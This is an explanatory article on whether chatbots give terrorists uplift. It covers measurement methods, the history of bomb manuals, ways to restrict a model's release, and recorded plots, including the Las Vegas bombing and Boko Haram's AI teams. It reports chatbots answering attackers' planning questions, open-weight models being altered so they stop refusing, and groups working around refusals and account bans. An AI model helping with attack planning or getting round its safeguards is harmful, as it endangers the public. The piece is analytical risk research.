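# Fear of AI-assisted terrorism, the evidence on whether chatbots help attackers, and the release of AI models

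## The worry, what uplift means, and how a release can be restricted

AI-assisted terrorism is the use of artificial intelligence to prepare or carry out a violent attack on the public. Most of the concern is about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary language. One fear is that a chatbot will help an angry person plan a shooting or build a bomb. This fear grew after the Las Vegas explosion of January 2025, whose perpetrator had consulted ChatGPT. Another fear is that a chatbot will help someone with little scientific training make a weapon that could kill thousands. AI developers cite such fears when they withhold a model or limit what it will do.

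Researchers use the term uplift for how much further a person gets with a chatbot than without it. Would-be attackers already have search engines, libraries, forums and each other, so proof that a chatbot can produce dangerous information is only weak evidence of uplift. Much of the argument over AI and terrorism is about how large uplift is and how to measure it.

### The steps of an attack

An attacker needs an intention to do harm, a target, knowledge of a method, materials, the skill to use them, and enough luck to carry out the plan before being stopped. In a study at Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) divided attack planning into similar steps and had experts score each one. The researchers supplied the target and the motive. Volunteers in a study have no wish to hurt anyone, so a design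 like this cannot show whether a chatbot creates or strengthens that wish.

Knowledge is the step where a chatbot most obviously matters. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, the terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke followed online discussions among Islamic State supporters. The few who talked about using chatbots for operations mostly wanted difficult material broken into digestible steps, as ordinary users do. Broekaert and Clarke also expect attackers to ask for help choosing targets and gathering public information about them. A chatbot can advise an attacker on how to get materials, but the attacker still has to get them.

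Opinions differ on whether chatbots can supply skill. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions convey poorly. Broekaert and Clarke say, for example, that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017 mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died. A besieged group also loses supplies, so the loss of skill may not explain the whole decline. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions and diagnoses mistakes might replace some of a mentor's help, which a manual cannot do. Experiments are needed to find out how much of that help a chatbot can provide.

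### Common attacks and rare ones

Conventional attacks use ordinary explosives, firearms, vehicles, blades or fire. CBRN attacks use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and are far rarer. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 58 attacks in the European Union in 2024. Arson accounted for 22 of them, followed by bombing, stabbing and shooting, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*.

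The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks worldwide since 1970, according to Our World in Data's *Share of deaths from terrorism*. Over nearly the same period, *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 chemical incidents, and *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 attacks with biological agents. Together, these equal about two for every thousand attacks in the database. Counts vary with the definition, and *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* finds 565 CBRN events between 1990 and 2020, but that is still a small fraction of the total.

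How much AI could help an attacker depends on the kind of attack. Someone who attacks with a knife or a car needs almost no instruction, so a chatbot can add little, though a bomb takes more know-how. With CBRN weapons, nearly everyone fails or never tries, so a tool that removed the main obstacle could make a large difference. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe and the more likely ones only moderately more severe, but they warn that small gains in efficiency can add up.

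### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with AI help than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually internet search. Let p be the share of people who succeed with internet search alone and q the share who succeed when they also have the AI. Uplift can be expressed as the ratio q ÷ p, where 1 means the AI made no difference, or as the difference q − p, in percentage points. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison between very different tasks.

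The ratio alone can be misleading. Suppose AI doubles the success rate of two hypothetical attacks, one very hard and one fairly easy.

| | Success with internet search | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attack | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 points | 1 |
| Easy attack | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 points | 200 |

"AI doubles the success rate" is true of both rows. The difference shows how far apart they are, but it leaves out how many people try and how much harm a success does. If the hard attack kills 10,000 people and the easy one kills five, a thousand attempts at each would mean 10,000 extra deaths from the hard attack and 1,000 from the easy one. Nobody expects a thousand attempts at the hard attack. A tiny difference on a rare weapon may still deserve more worry than a large difference on a common one, depending on how many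 attempts we guess there will be.

An attack also requires several steps, and the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of those who try find the right knowledge, half of those get the materials, and 1% of those have the skill. Overall success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.25%. If a chatbot made the knowledge step certain, success would double to 0.5%, but that is only two or three more successes per thousand attempts. If it made the materials certain as well, success would reach 1% and rise no further, because 99 people in 100 would still lack the skill. A chatbot that only raised the share of people with the skill from 1% to 10% would bring overall success to 2.5%.

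The mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More* gives a similar result for biological risks: when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most. When many steps are necessary, a biological release most likely comes from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. Biosecurity experts interviewed by Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, doubted that any single technical step blocks every attempt. They pictured layers of imperfect defence. If they are right, an AI that weakens several layers at once has a multiplied effect.

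The ratio has no finite value when nobody succeeds without AI, because p is then zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that warrants the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable if p really is zero, but a small study can record no successes even when p is above zero. If none of 20 people in the control group (the participants who do the same task without the AI) succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, by the usual 95% standard.

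### Knowledge, answers, performance and attacks

In public debate, people often mix up what a model knows, what it will say, what a person does better with it, and how many attacks result.

Developers usually test what a model knows with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They test what it will say with red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful answers out of it. The results can differ because a model may refuse to share what it knows. An answer that looks alarming may also be useless to the person who receives it, or no better than the first page of search results. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming testers stop as soon as harmful content appears, and rarely compare the results with what a motivated person could do using ordinary tools.

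Measuring uplift requires an experiment with people. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, so that a difference between the groups points to the AI's effect rather than to who chose to use it. Participants can perform well below what the model can do alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them and had little or no training in the field.

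The Amazon study also shows this gap. Gupta and colleagues recruited people with a little relevant education, at least one college course for most of the domains and no completed degree, and had them write attack plans. Some had only a search engine, and others had a model from the start. Another group planned without the model on one day and revised with it on the next. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group each came from. Plans written with the model were sometimes rated on a par with expert instruction, yet the study confirmed "material uplift", a statistically significant gain of meaningful size over public tools, in only one of the four CBRN domains, the radiological. The two-day comparison is the weaker part of the design, because plans may improve with a second day anyway and no group got a second day without the model. The study also scored only written plans,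 so it doesn't show whether a better plan would lead to a working weapon.

Specialists do not use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, means help with real-world harm. Anthropic uses the word for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks without defining a method, and OpenAI has used it for one model's improvement over an earlier one, which involves no human.

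Researchers also disagree about how much proof to demand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict threshold for new causal claims, requiring that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 200 trials. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the more usual one in 20 and emphasize recruiting enough people, because they think missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an account of a pilot study, rejects formal hypothesis tests here and prefers a detailed description of how people work with the AI. The disagreement matters most when a trial finds "no significant difference", because a small trial may have had too few participants to detect one. Vaccaro and colleagues would want evidence that any effect is below a limit set in advance before anyone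 calls the model safe.

Estimating the risk of attacks from uplift takes further assumptions, which Righetti states unusually openly. He considers individuals or very small groups who might cause an epidemic, and supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a dangerous virus and also helps with the operational planning. He estimates that this raises the number of people able to do it without getting caught from 89,000 to 981,000, though almost none of them would ever try. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which is about a sevenfold increase but less than one percentage point, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. His 90% ranges for the two probabilities overlap heavily (0.02% to 1.4%, and 0.15% to 13%). Eleven reviewers, a mix of subject experts and forecasters with strong records, gave somewhat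 lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These figures are structured guesses, but readers who doubt the conclusion can see which guess they would have to reject.

### Bomb manuals before chatbots

People had much of this argument in the 1990s, about books and the early web. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb online, and Congress asked for a study. The US Department of Justice (1997) found that the Library of Congress held at least 50 publications substantially devoted to such instructions, and that one website listed more than 110 texts. Investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempts between 1985 and June 1996 had recovered literature that suspects got from the internet. The department concluded that manuals would keep playing "a significant role" in attacks. But it called its evidence circumstantial, since owning a manual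 does not prove using it, and said it had "no empirical data" on what share, if any, of a recent rise in bombings came from easier access to instructions. It had shown that instructions were available, but had not measured what is now called uplift. The journalist McCullagh (1997), in *Bombs Away*, called the report fear-mongering. Reed (1996), in *Publishing Do-It-Yourself Munitions Books Increases the Risk of Terrorism*, had argued that the manuals endangered Americans even though the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected them.

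The law that followed in 1999, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), left the manuals legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law makes it a crime to teach or distribute information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends it to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Senator Dianne Feinstein first proposed a ban in 1995, and the Senate approved versions of it several times before one got through negotiations with the House. The main difficulty was free speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government may punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Justice Department reasoned that instructing a particular person for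 a particular crime is closer to aiding that crime than to advocating it, and Congress wrote the law largely on that basis.

### Ways to restrict a release

A publisher cannot take back a manual or watch who reads it. The developer of a chatbot can do both, as long as the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Some developers promise in advance to add protections when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that they define beforehand. The options are these:

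- Withhold the model, or use it only inside the company. This prevents misuse by outsiders and also denies everyone else the benefits.
- Stage the release. A small group gets the model first, and access widens as the developer learns how people use it.
- Filter requests and answers. Developers train models to refuse, and many add a classifier, a separate program that blocks exchanges it judges dangerous. Filters change what a model will say and leave what it knows intact. They also stop some students, doctors and researchers with good reasons to ask.
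- Vet the users. Under trusted access, only people or organisations that the developer has checked get the model, or get it with fewer filters.
- Ban accounts. This depends on someone noticing the misuse, and a banned user can turn to another service.
- Keep the weights private. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.

The choice about whether to release a model's weights affects all the others. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so the developer can't ban a user's account or recall the copies. Users can also alter the model so that it stops refusing requests. Broekaert and Clarke point out that these users' questions never pass through the developer's systems, where staff or the police might find them. They found Islamic State supporters who had noticed this, including one who recommended local models because no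 company could report the user to the authorities. Open weights also let outside researchers inspect a model for flaws. Open-weight models are often less capable than the best hosted ones, but an attacker with modest aims may not need the most capable model.

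## The Las Vegas explosion of January 2025 and the plots recorded since

On New Year's Day 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck blew up outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The man inside, Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before. He was a 37-year-old master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces who had deployed twice to Afghanistan. Seven other people suffered minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage, according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025). In notes he left, Livelsberger called the explosion a stunt and a "wake up call" for the country, and wrote that he needed to "cleanse" his mind of the comrades he had lost and the lives he had taken. The FBI thought the bombing was probably a suicide. He had no criminal record, and neither the FBI nor the Las Vegas police had been watching him.

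Six days later the police announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. He had asked how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself, CBS News reported in *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. According to the Associated Press, he also asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, where he had first considered carrying out the plan. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer" and said it was the first incident he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that the chatbot had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

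McMahill and OpenAI could both be right, because McMahill was describing what Livelsberger did and OpenAI was describing what ChatGPT's answers contained. Neither said how the attack would have gone without ChatGPT. The information was public, but a chatbot can still give some uplift by supplying public facts that a person would otherwise have spent a week finding or never found.

### What Livelsberger would have lacked without ChatGPT

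A chatbot was unlikely to add much to Livelsberger's abilities, because Special Forces soldiers spend years training with weapons and many also train with explosives. He rented the truck and bought guns. Most of his reported questions were about things the army does not teach, such as what a shop sells, what a state permits and how to get an anonymous phone. He could probably have answered most of them in an evening with a search engine. Several are also innocent on their own, since many people want to know whether fireworks are legal where they are going. A chatbot that refused all such questions would mostly be refusing people with no violent plans.

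The question about the amount of explosive is the best support for the sheriff's claim, because it concerns the design of the device. But the police described only the topics of the questions. Judging how much ChatGPT helped Livelsberger would require knowing what it answered, whether the answer was right, whether he followed it and whether he already knew it. When McMahill spoke, investigators had not finished examining Livelsberger's laptop, phone and watch. They had also not yet determined what set off the explosion, but thought it might have been the shot Livelsberger killed himself with.

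On this evidence, ChatGPT probably saved Livelsberger some time, but there is no sign that it gave him an ability he lacked. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model. Someone with no military training might have gained more from the same answers, but this case can't show how much.

### How many plots have involved chatbots

Several groups have since tried to collect the cases. Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova (2026), in *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, a study for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, looked for terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America in which plotters used generative AI to help prepare an attack. They set aside the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. They report "at least eleven" plots identified since the beginning of 2025, a minimum consistent with the twelve violent plots they analysed.

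Twelve plots across two continents and almost two years are thin support for the statement by Renard and his colleagues that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities". In the European Union alone, ten countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, according to Cook's (2026) Associated Press report, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*. About half of those attacks failed or were stopped by the authorities, and six people died. Known plots involving a chatbot are therefore a small share of the total, though the true share must be higher, because nobody checks every plotter's chat history and publishes the findings.

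There can also be very little information about a single case. ICCT opens with a teenager arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" but have withheld most other details, so a reader can't tell whether he asked it for a map or for help with a weapon.

Another database covers plots and attacks from 2025 in which AI played a part in operational planning. Its compilers, writing in Small Wars Journal (2025), sort the uses into learning, visualising and refining. Plotters learned about subjects from avoiding detection to explosives. Some made images of their planned attacks. Others discussed their tactics with a chatbot and got advice fitted to their own situation, including how to obtain materials. A search engine can serve fairly well for learning, but it is much worse for refining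 tactics because its results do not adapt to what a person has already tried. If chatbots do give ordinary attackers uplift, personal advice is a likely source of it.

The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorists' use of the internet. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the organisation's tracker held more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The tracker counts incidents of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". This definition is broader than ICCT's because it has no regional limit and "mass violence" can include a shooting with no political aim, so the two totals do not conflict. In November, *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, an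 article on the Czech news site Novinky.cz, still gave the same totals for cases and deaths. These figures are too rounded to show whether the tracker had grown in between.

The tracker links 70 deaths to incidents in which AI assisted, but does not separate them by how much the AI mattered. If a man asked a chatbot about ammunition and then killed eight people with a rifle he had owned for years, all eight deaths would be linked to AI, even if they would have happened anyway. The number of people who died because of AI could therefore be anywhere from zero to 70.

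### Palm Springs, Pirkkala and New Delhi

In May 2025 a bomber attacked a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. US federal authorities later said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also charged a second man with supplying him with explosive materials. If the charge was right, the bomber had human help getting materials, which no chatbot could have supplied, and that help may have mattered more than the chatbot did.

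The same month, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three fellow pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The German broadcaster DW reports that he wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. In it he said he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting", and an EU document on the case gave no political motive, according to Cook. The boy allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups and recorded the attack on Snapchat. The attack was a violent incident that involved AI, but a stabbing takes almost no technical knowledge, and a manifesto serves to publicize an attack. The manifesto is not evidence that ChatGPT made the boy better able to hurt anyone.

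The claim about the explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 is more serious. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that members of a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. The explosion was deadly, and a cell is closer to the traditional picture of terrorism than a suicidal soldier or a schoolboy. But the finding comes from a monitoring group, so it deserves less confidence than a court verdict reached after the evidence was challenged. It also concerns only research, which leaves open whether the cell used what it found and whether it had other sources of expertise.

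Sometimes the only evidence that AI played a role is the suspect's own claim. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) mentions a case involving an improvised bomb on subway tracks in New York, in which the man claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. He might have been boasting or shifting some of the blame. GNET concludes that AI's specific impact is difficult to determine in each of its examples.

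### Why a count of cases cannot measure uplift

Measuring uplift requires comparing how plotters do with and without AI, and a list of plotters who used chatbots covers only half of that comparison. Checking whether they carried out attacks more often than plotters who used no AI would still mislead, because people choose whether to use a chatbot. If the least competent plotters rely on chatbots most, they will fail more often than the others, and AI will look useless even if it helped every one of them. If the most determined plotters use every tool they can find, AI will look more helpful than it was.

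The counts can also grow without any change in the danger. The number of recorded cases is roughly

N × u × d

where N is the number of plots, u is the share of plotters who use a chatbot for planning, and d is the chance that investigators discover this and make it public. Take an invented example with 200 plots a year. In the first year 10% of plotters use chatbots and a quarter of those cases come to light, which makes five recorded cases. A few years later chatbots are everywhere. Now 40% of plotters use them, and because detectives have learned to look, half of the cases come to light. The count is 40. It has risen eightfold, while the number of plots has stayed the same and nobody in the example has become any better at attacking people. Plotters also use phones and online maps, for the same reason that everyone else does.

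If AI were drawing more people into violence or making plots feel more feasible, the number of attacks should rise. Europol's figures show no such rise in the EU, where reported attacks fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025. Attacks rise and fall for many reasons, so this decline doesn't show that chatbots are harmless.

Most cases become public because police have arrested someone or searched a dead attacker's devices, and careless people are more likely to be arrested. NDTV's *Not a minor problem* reports that, according to the Global Terrorism Index 2026, the authorities foiled 97% of plots involving minors between 2022 and 2025, against 68% of plots by adults alone. Cases drawn from arrests will therefore include many teenagers who talked too much, few people who planned quietly, and even fewer who ran an open-weight model on their own computer and left no record with any company. If those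 people get more from AI than the teenagers do, the published cases understate the problem.

People who abandon a plot after a chatbot refuses to help or gives them a wrong answer never enter a database. In some recorded cases, the chatbot may have hurt the attacker's chances by giving bad advice or leaving a chat log that led the police to them. A tracker would still list these as incidents in which AI assisted.

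Case records are still useful for showing what real plotters ask about, which helps researchers choose realistic tasks for experiments. They can also help in studying intention. Varga, writing for GNET in July 2026, uses Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Pirkkala and other cases to ask whether ordinary chatbots can shape a person's grievance and resolve with no extremist group involved. Even a single case could be strong evidence that a chatbot made a difference, if the chat log showed that someone had tried and failed to make a weapon, that the chatbot then found the mistake, and that the next attempt worked. The Las Vegas police released no evidence of that kind.

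### Efficiency and new abilities

The fullest sceptical argument comes from three security researchers at Coventry University, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*. They ask what terrorists can do with generative AI that they could not do before. For target research, they find "efficiency gains rather than novel capabilities". A chatbot collects information about a site or a person faster than an attacker could alone, but attackers have been able to study targets from a laptop for years, and a chatbot that invents facts can mislead them. For new methods of attack, they find many scenarios but little evidence of a workable path from a prompt to a weapon. CBRN weapons still take a great deal of skill. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has yet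 to show a serious operational capability.

Glazzard and his colleagues also point to a poor record of predicting terrorist threats. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was a large part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, attackers were turning to knives and vehicles. Terrorists adopt new communication technology early, as they did with television and social media, but for the attack itself they prefer whatever is cheap and at hand. Glazzard and his colleagues warn that alarm diverts money and attention from likelier threats to an imagined catastrophe, and that public fear can reinforce itself until governments act on very little evidence.

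The history is a good reason to distrust forecasts based only on imagination. However, the claim about efficiency is weaker than it looks because it rests partly on case studies, which can neither prove nor rule out uplift without a comparison group. The evidence is limited mostly because few people have looked for it. Glazzard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 28 studies on AI and terrorism, only one of which discussed, in passing, how terrorists benefit from easier access to information.

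Violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are inexpensive, easy to get and easy to use, as Broekaert and Clarke note, drawing on the work of the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin. A chatbot has all of these qualities, as Glazzard and colleagues accept. Their argument that extremists prefer cheap and simple tools therefore gives much more reason to doubt that extremists will use exotic AI-designed weapons than to doubt that a would-be bomber will type questions into a free app.

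A widely known method can still be new to the person using it. Organisations such as the Islamic State have long had bomb-makers and planners, so a chatbot may only help them work faster. But people acting alone carried out 93% of attacks in the West over the past five years, according to NDTV, and they have no bomb-maker to ask. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers used to get encouragement and support from "virtual planners", group members in conflict zones who contacted them over social media. Dass does not think AI has replaced these planners, but says that lone actors have now turned to it for support to a certain extent. That support could give a new ability to someone who would never have found a planner.

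So far the results support the sceptics. Young amateurs have the most to gain from chatbots, and the authorities have foiled nearly all of their plots. That rate depends on how easily police find the plotters as well as how capable they are, and a single figure for 2022 to 2025 can't show whether it changed as chatbots improved. Accounts conflict on how much terrorists use the tools at all. Glazzard and colleagues cite an unpublished 2026 paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, who observed that jihadists appear not to be using generative AI and attributed this to a lack of operational need. ICCT cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants told researchers from Cambridge that they "use it a lot".

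## What former Boko Haram members said about using chatbots

The Boko Haram interviews that ICCT cites come from *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy. The title is a quote from a former commander. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria with two rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the Islamic State's network. Fighting that involves the movement has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

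She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The interviews mostly concern 2023 and 2024, though one man could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The chatbots the men remembered were therefore much weaker than today's and had older safeguards.

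In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says people were willing to talk to her because she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and done a lot of trust building. People reached through years of contacts are not a random sample of fighters, and men who left may differ from men who stayed, so their accounts can show that a practice existed but are a poor guide to how common it was. The accounts can be checked to some extent. Juelich held about two interviews per person, so she could return to earlier answers. Members of both factions also described outside training and special AI units, and rivals have little reason to coordinate a story, although former members may have met after they left.

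### Trainers and AI units

HSToday reports that foreign operatives repeatedly trained selected ISWAP commanders between 2023 and 2025. They brought laptops, set up accounts and gave help afterwards. One session gathered 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026), a former commander recalls a workshop around a big screen, where he first saw OpenAI's logo. Members of JAS said that other jihadist contacts had trained them.

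Both factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International. The teams asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with planning attacks, maintaining captured weapons and designing explosive devices, and turned the answers into advice for commanders. After a mission, they asked what had gone wrong. The chatbots sometimes refused and the companies sometimes suspended accounts, but interviewees called these obstacles manageable. Foot soldiers could not use the tools. In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich says their leaders did not trust them with phones or the internet either.

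These accounts are hard to reconcile with Hegghammer's observation that jihadists appear not to be using generative AI. Part of the explanation may be where researchers have looked. France 24 reports that until recently they mostly judged jihadist groups' use of AI from traces in online forums and Telegram groups. A commander in a forest camp asking a chatbot about a rifle would not show up there. Juelich argues that the groups have reasons to hide what they do with AI, while their online supporters discuss it openly.

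### The motorcycle jumps

In the study's best-known story, a defensive trench kept Boko Haram fighters on motorcycles out of a Nigerian military base, according to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*. "We saw in a movie how motorcycles can jump over bridges," a former ISWAP member told Juelich. The group described the problem to a chatbot and got back a series of steps. Mechanics modified the motorcycles, and riders practised on trenches they had dug. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The former member said they could get across in the next attack.

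AI may not have provided a new ability here. The idea came from a film, the mechanics already knew motorcycles, and the leaders were willing to lose men. If the two figures cover everyone who tried, about seven in ten riders died. Perhaps the advice was bad, the riders ignored it, or the jump is that dangerous even with good advice. The survivors may also have learned more from watching others fail than from the advice.

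Without the chatbot, the group might have tried the jump anyway, with more or fewer deaths, or looked for another way in. The chatbot's main effect might have been to make a film stunt seem feasible. An engineer could judge the advice from the chat log, but the log could not show what the fighters would have done without the chatbot.

### What the group would have done otherwise

The effect of chatbots is easiest to judge for captured weapons, because the interviewees described how they got help before. Boko Haram gets much of its equipment by raiding army bases. When fighters came back with a weapon they did not know, they used to ask contacts in the Islamic State's network and wait for a reply or for a trainer to arrive. Now, Juelich says, commanders ask a chatbot. They get similar help sooner, so the uplift is the time saved. That could be weeks or almost nothing, since a search engine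 might have identified many of the weapons just as fast.

Other benefits are harder to attribute to AI. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and that it then learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. Losing that many men is a reason to change tactics even without AI. Small units are an old idea that experienced commanders or the group's Islamic State contacts could have suggested.

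Former members also said that their bombs became more powerful after they consulted AI. This is the most worrying claim about conventional attacks, and it is plausible. But CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the people running the AI teams included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. Foreign operatives were also visiting the camps in the same years. Investigators could perhaps tell from bomb remains whether the designs had improved, but would struggle to say who or what had improved them. One man told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but others described people dying while they tried out explosives according to a chatbot's instructions. She could not tell whether the instructions were wrong or the men had carried them out badly.

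Armed drones are the best candidate for a new ability that ISWAP gained from AI. The group experimented for a long time, searched the internet and got foreign help, but interviewees said that specific answers from AI finally let it master the technique. The Las Vegas evidence lacked roughly this sequence of failure, advice and success. However, the interviewees were describing it from memory, and the foreign help may also have contributed. ISWAP also had experience with drones before ChatGPT existed. The Cipher Brief's *The Islamic State in West Africa Province is Growing in Strength* mentions reports in 2019 that the group was spying with drones more sophisticated than the Nigerian army's.

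*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* asked what terrorists can do with AI that they could not do before. Juelich replies that the answer depends on the reference point, since armed drones were new to ISWAP, though not to warfare. Her point is fair, because otherwise only a weapon that nobody had used before would count. But it does not settle whether AI or the foreign helpers made the difference, and according to HSToday, her study does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

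The trainers visited over about two years, so a researcher with good records, including which commander ran each attack, could in principle compare commanders trained early with those trained late. If the early group lost fewer men before the late group was trained, AI would be a more likely cause of the difference. But the trainers may have chosen the most capable commanders first, and may have taught them other things on the same visit.

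### How far to trust the testimony

In *The handler was the app*, Dexter Ingram, who led the US State Department's Office of Countering Violent Extremism, calls the study "field testimony, not server logs". He notes that it offers no forensic evidence and no proof that the fighters became more lethal. Most of the events were a year or more old when the men described them, and people more easily remember answers that worked than ones that failed. A former fighter might exaggerate to interest a researcher, or credit a chatbot with a bomb he designed himself. He might also play down what he knew because he feared prosecution or his old comrades.

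The rule about rank also makes these accounts harder to interpret. Ordinary fighters passed their questions up to a commander or an AI team and got answers back, so a man who says "AI told us" something may be repeating the judgement of a bomb-maker who read the chatbot's reply and corrected it. He has no way of knowing which parts came from the chatbot.

These weaknesses affect some claims more than others. A witness can easily know that foreigners brought laptops and a projector, or that his commander kept asking a chatbot questions, but he is much less likely to know why the next bomb was bigger. The study is therefore good evidence that Boko Haram adopted AI in an organised way, but weak evidence about how much the group gained from it.

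### Organised groups and lone attackers

Controlled studies usually test volunteers who have no materials and limited time. Boko Haram had weapons, workshops, experienced engineers and years to practise. Its members could try a chatbot's advice, see what failed, ask again and pool what they learned, which a laboratory study cannot reproduce.

Before the study appeared, Hall (2025), the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined generative AI in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*. Computer Weekly reported that he thought gains from it might be "incremental rather than dramatic" and would probably matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups. A group with its own bomb-makers has less to learn from a chatbot.

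Even if Hall is right about learning, a group can still turn a little learning into more harm. In the invented example of a lone attacker who needs knowledge, materials and skill, making the knowledge certain raised the chance of success from 0.25% to 0.5%. An organised group with a 70% chance of having the knowledge, 90% of having the materials and 80% of having the skill would succeed about 50% of the time. If a chatbot raised the first figure to 90%, the group would succeed about 65% of the time. Its chance of success would grow by a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2 for the lone attacker, but the increase would be 14 percentage points instead of a quarter of a point. The group also attacks repeatedly, so it would benefit many times.

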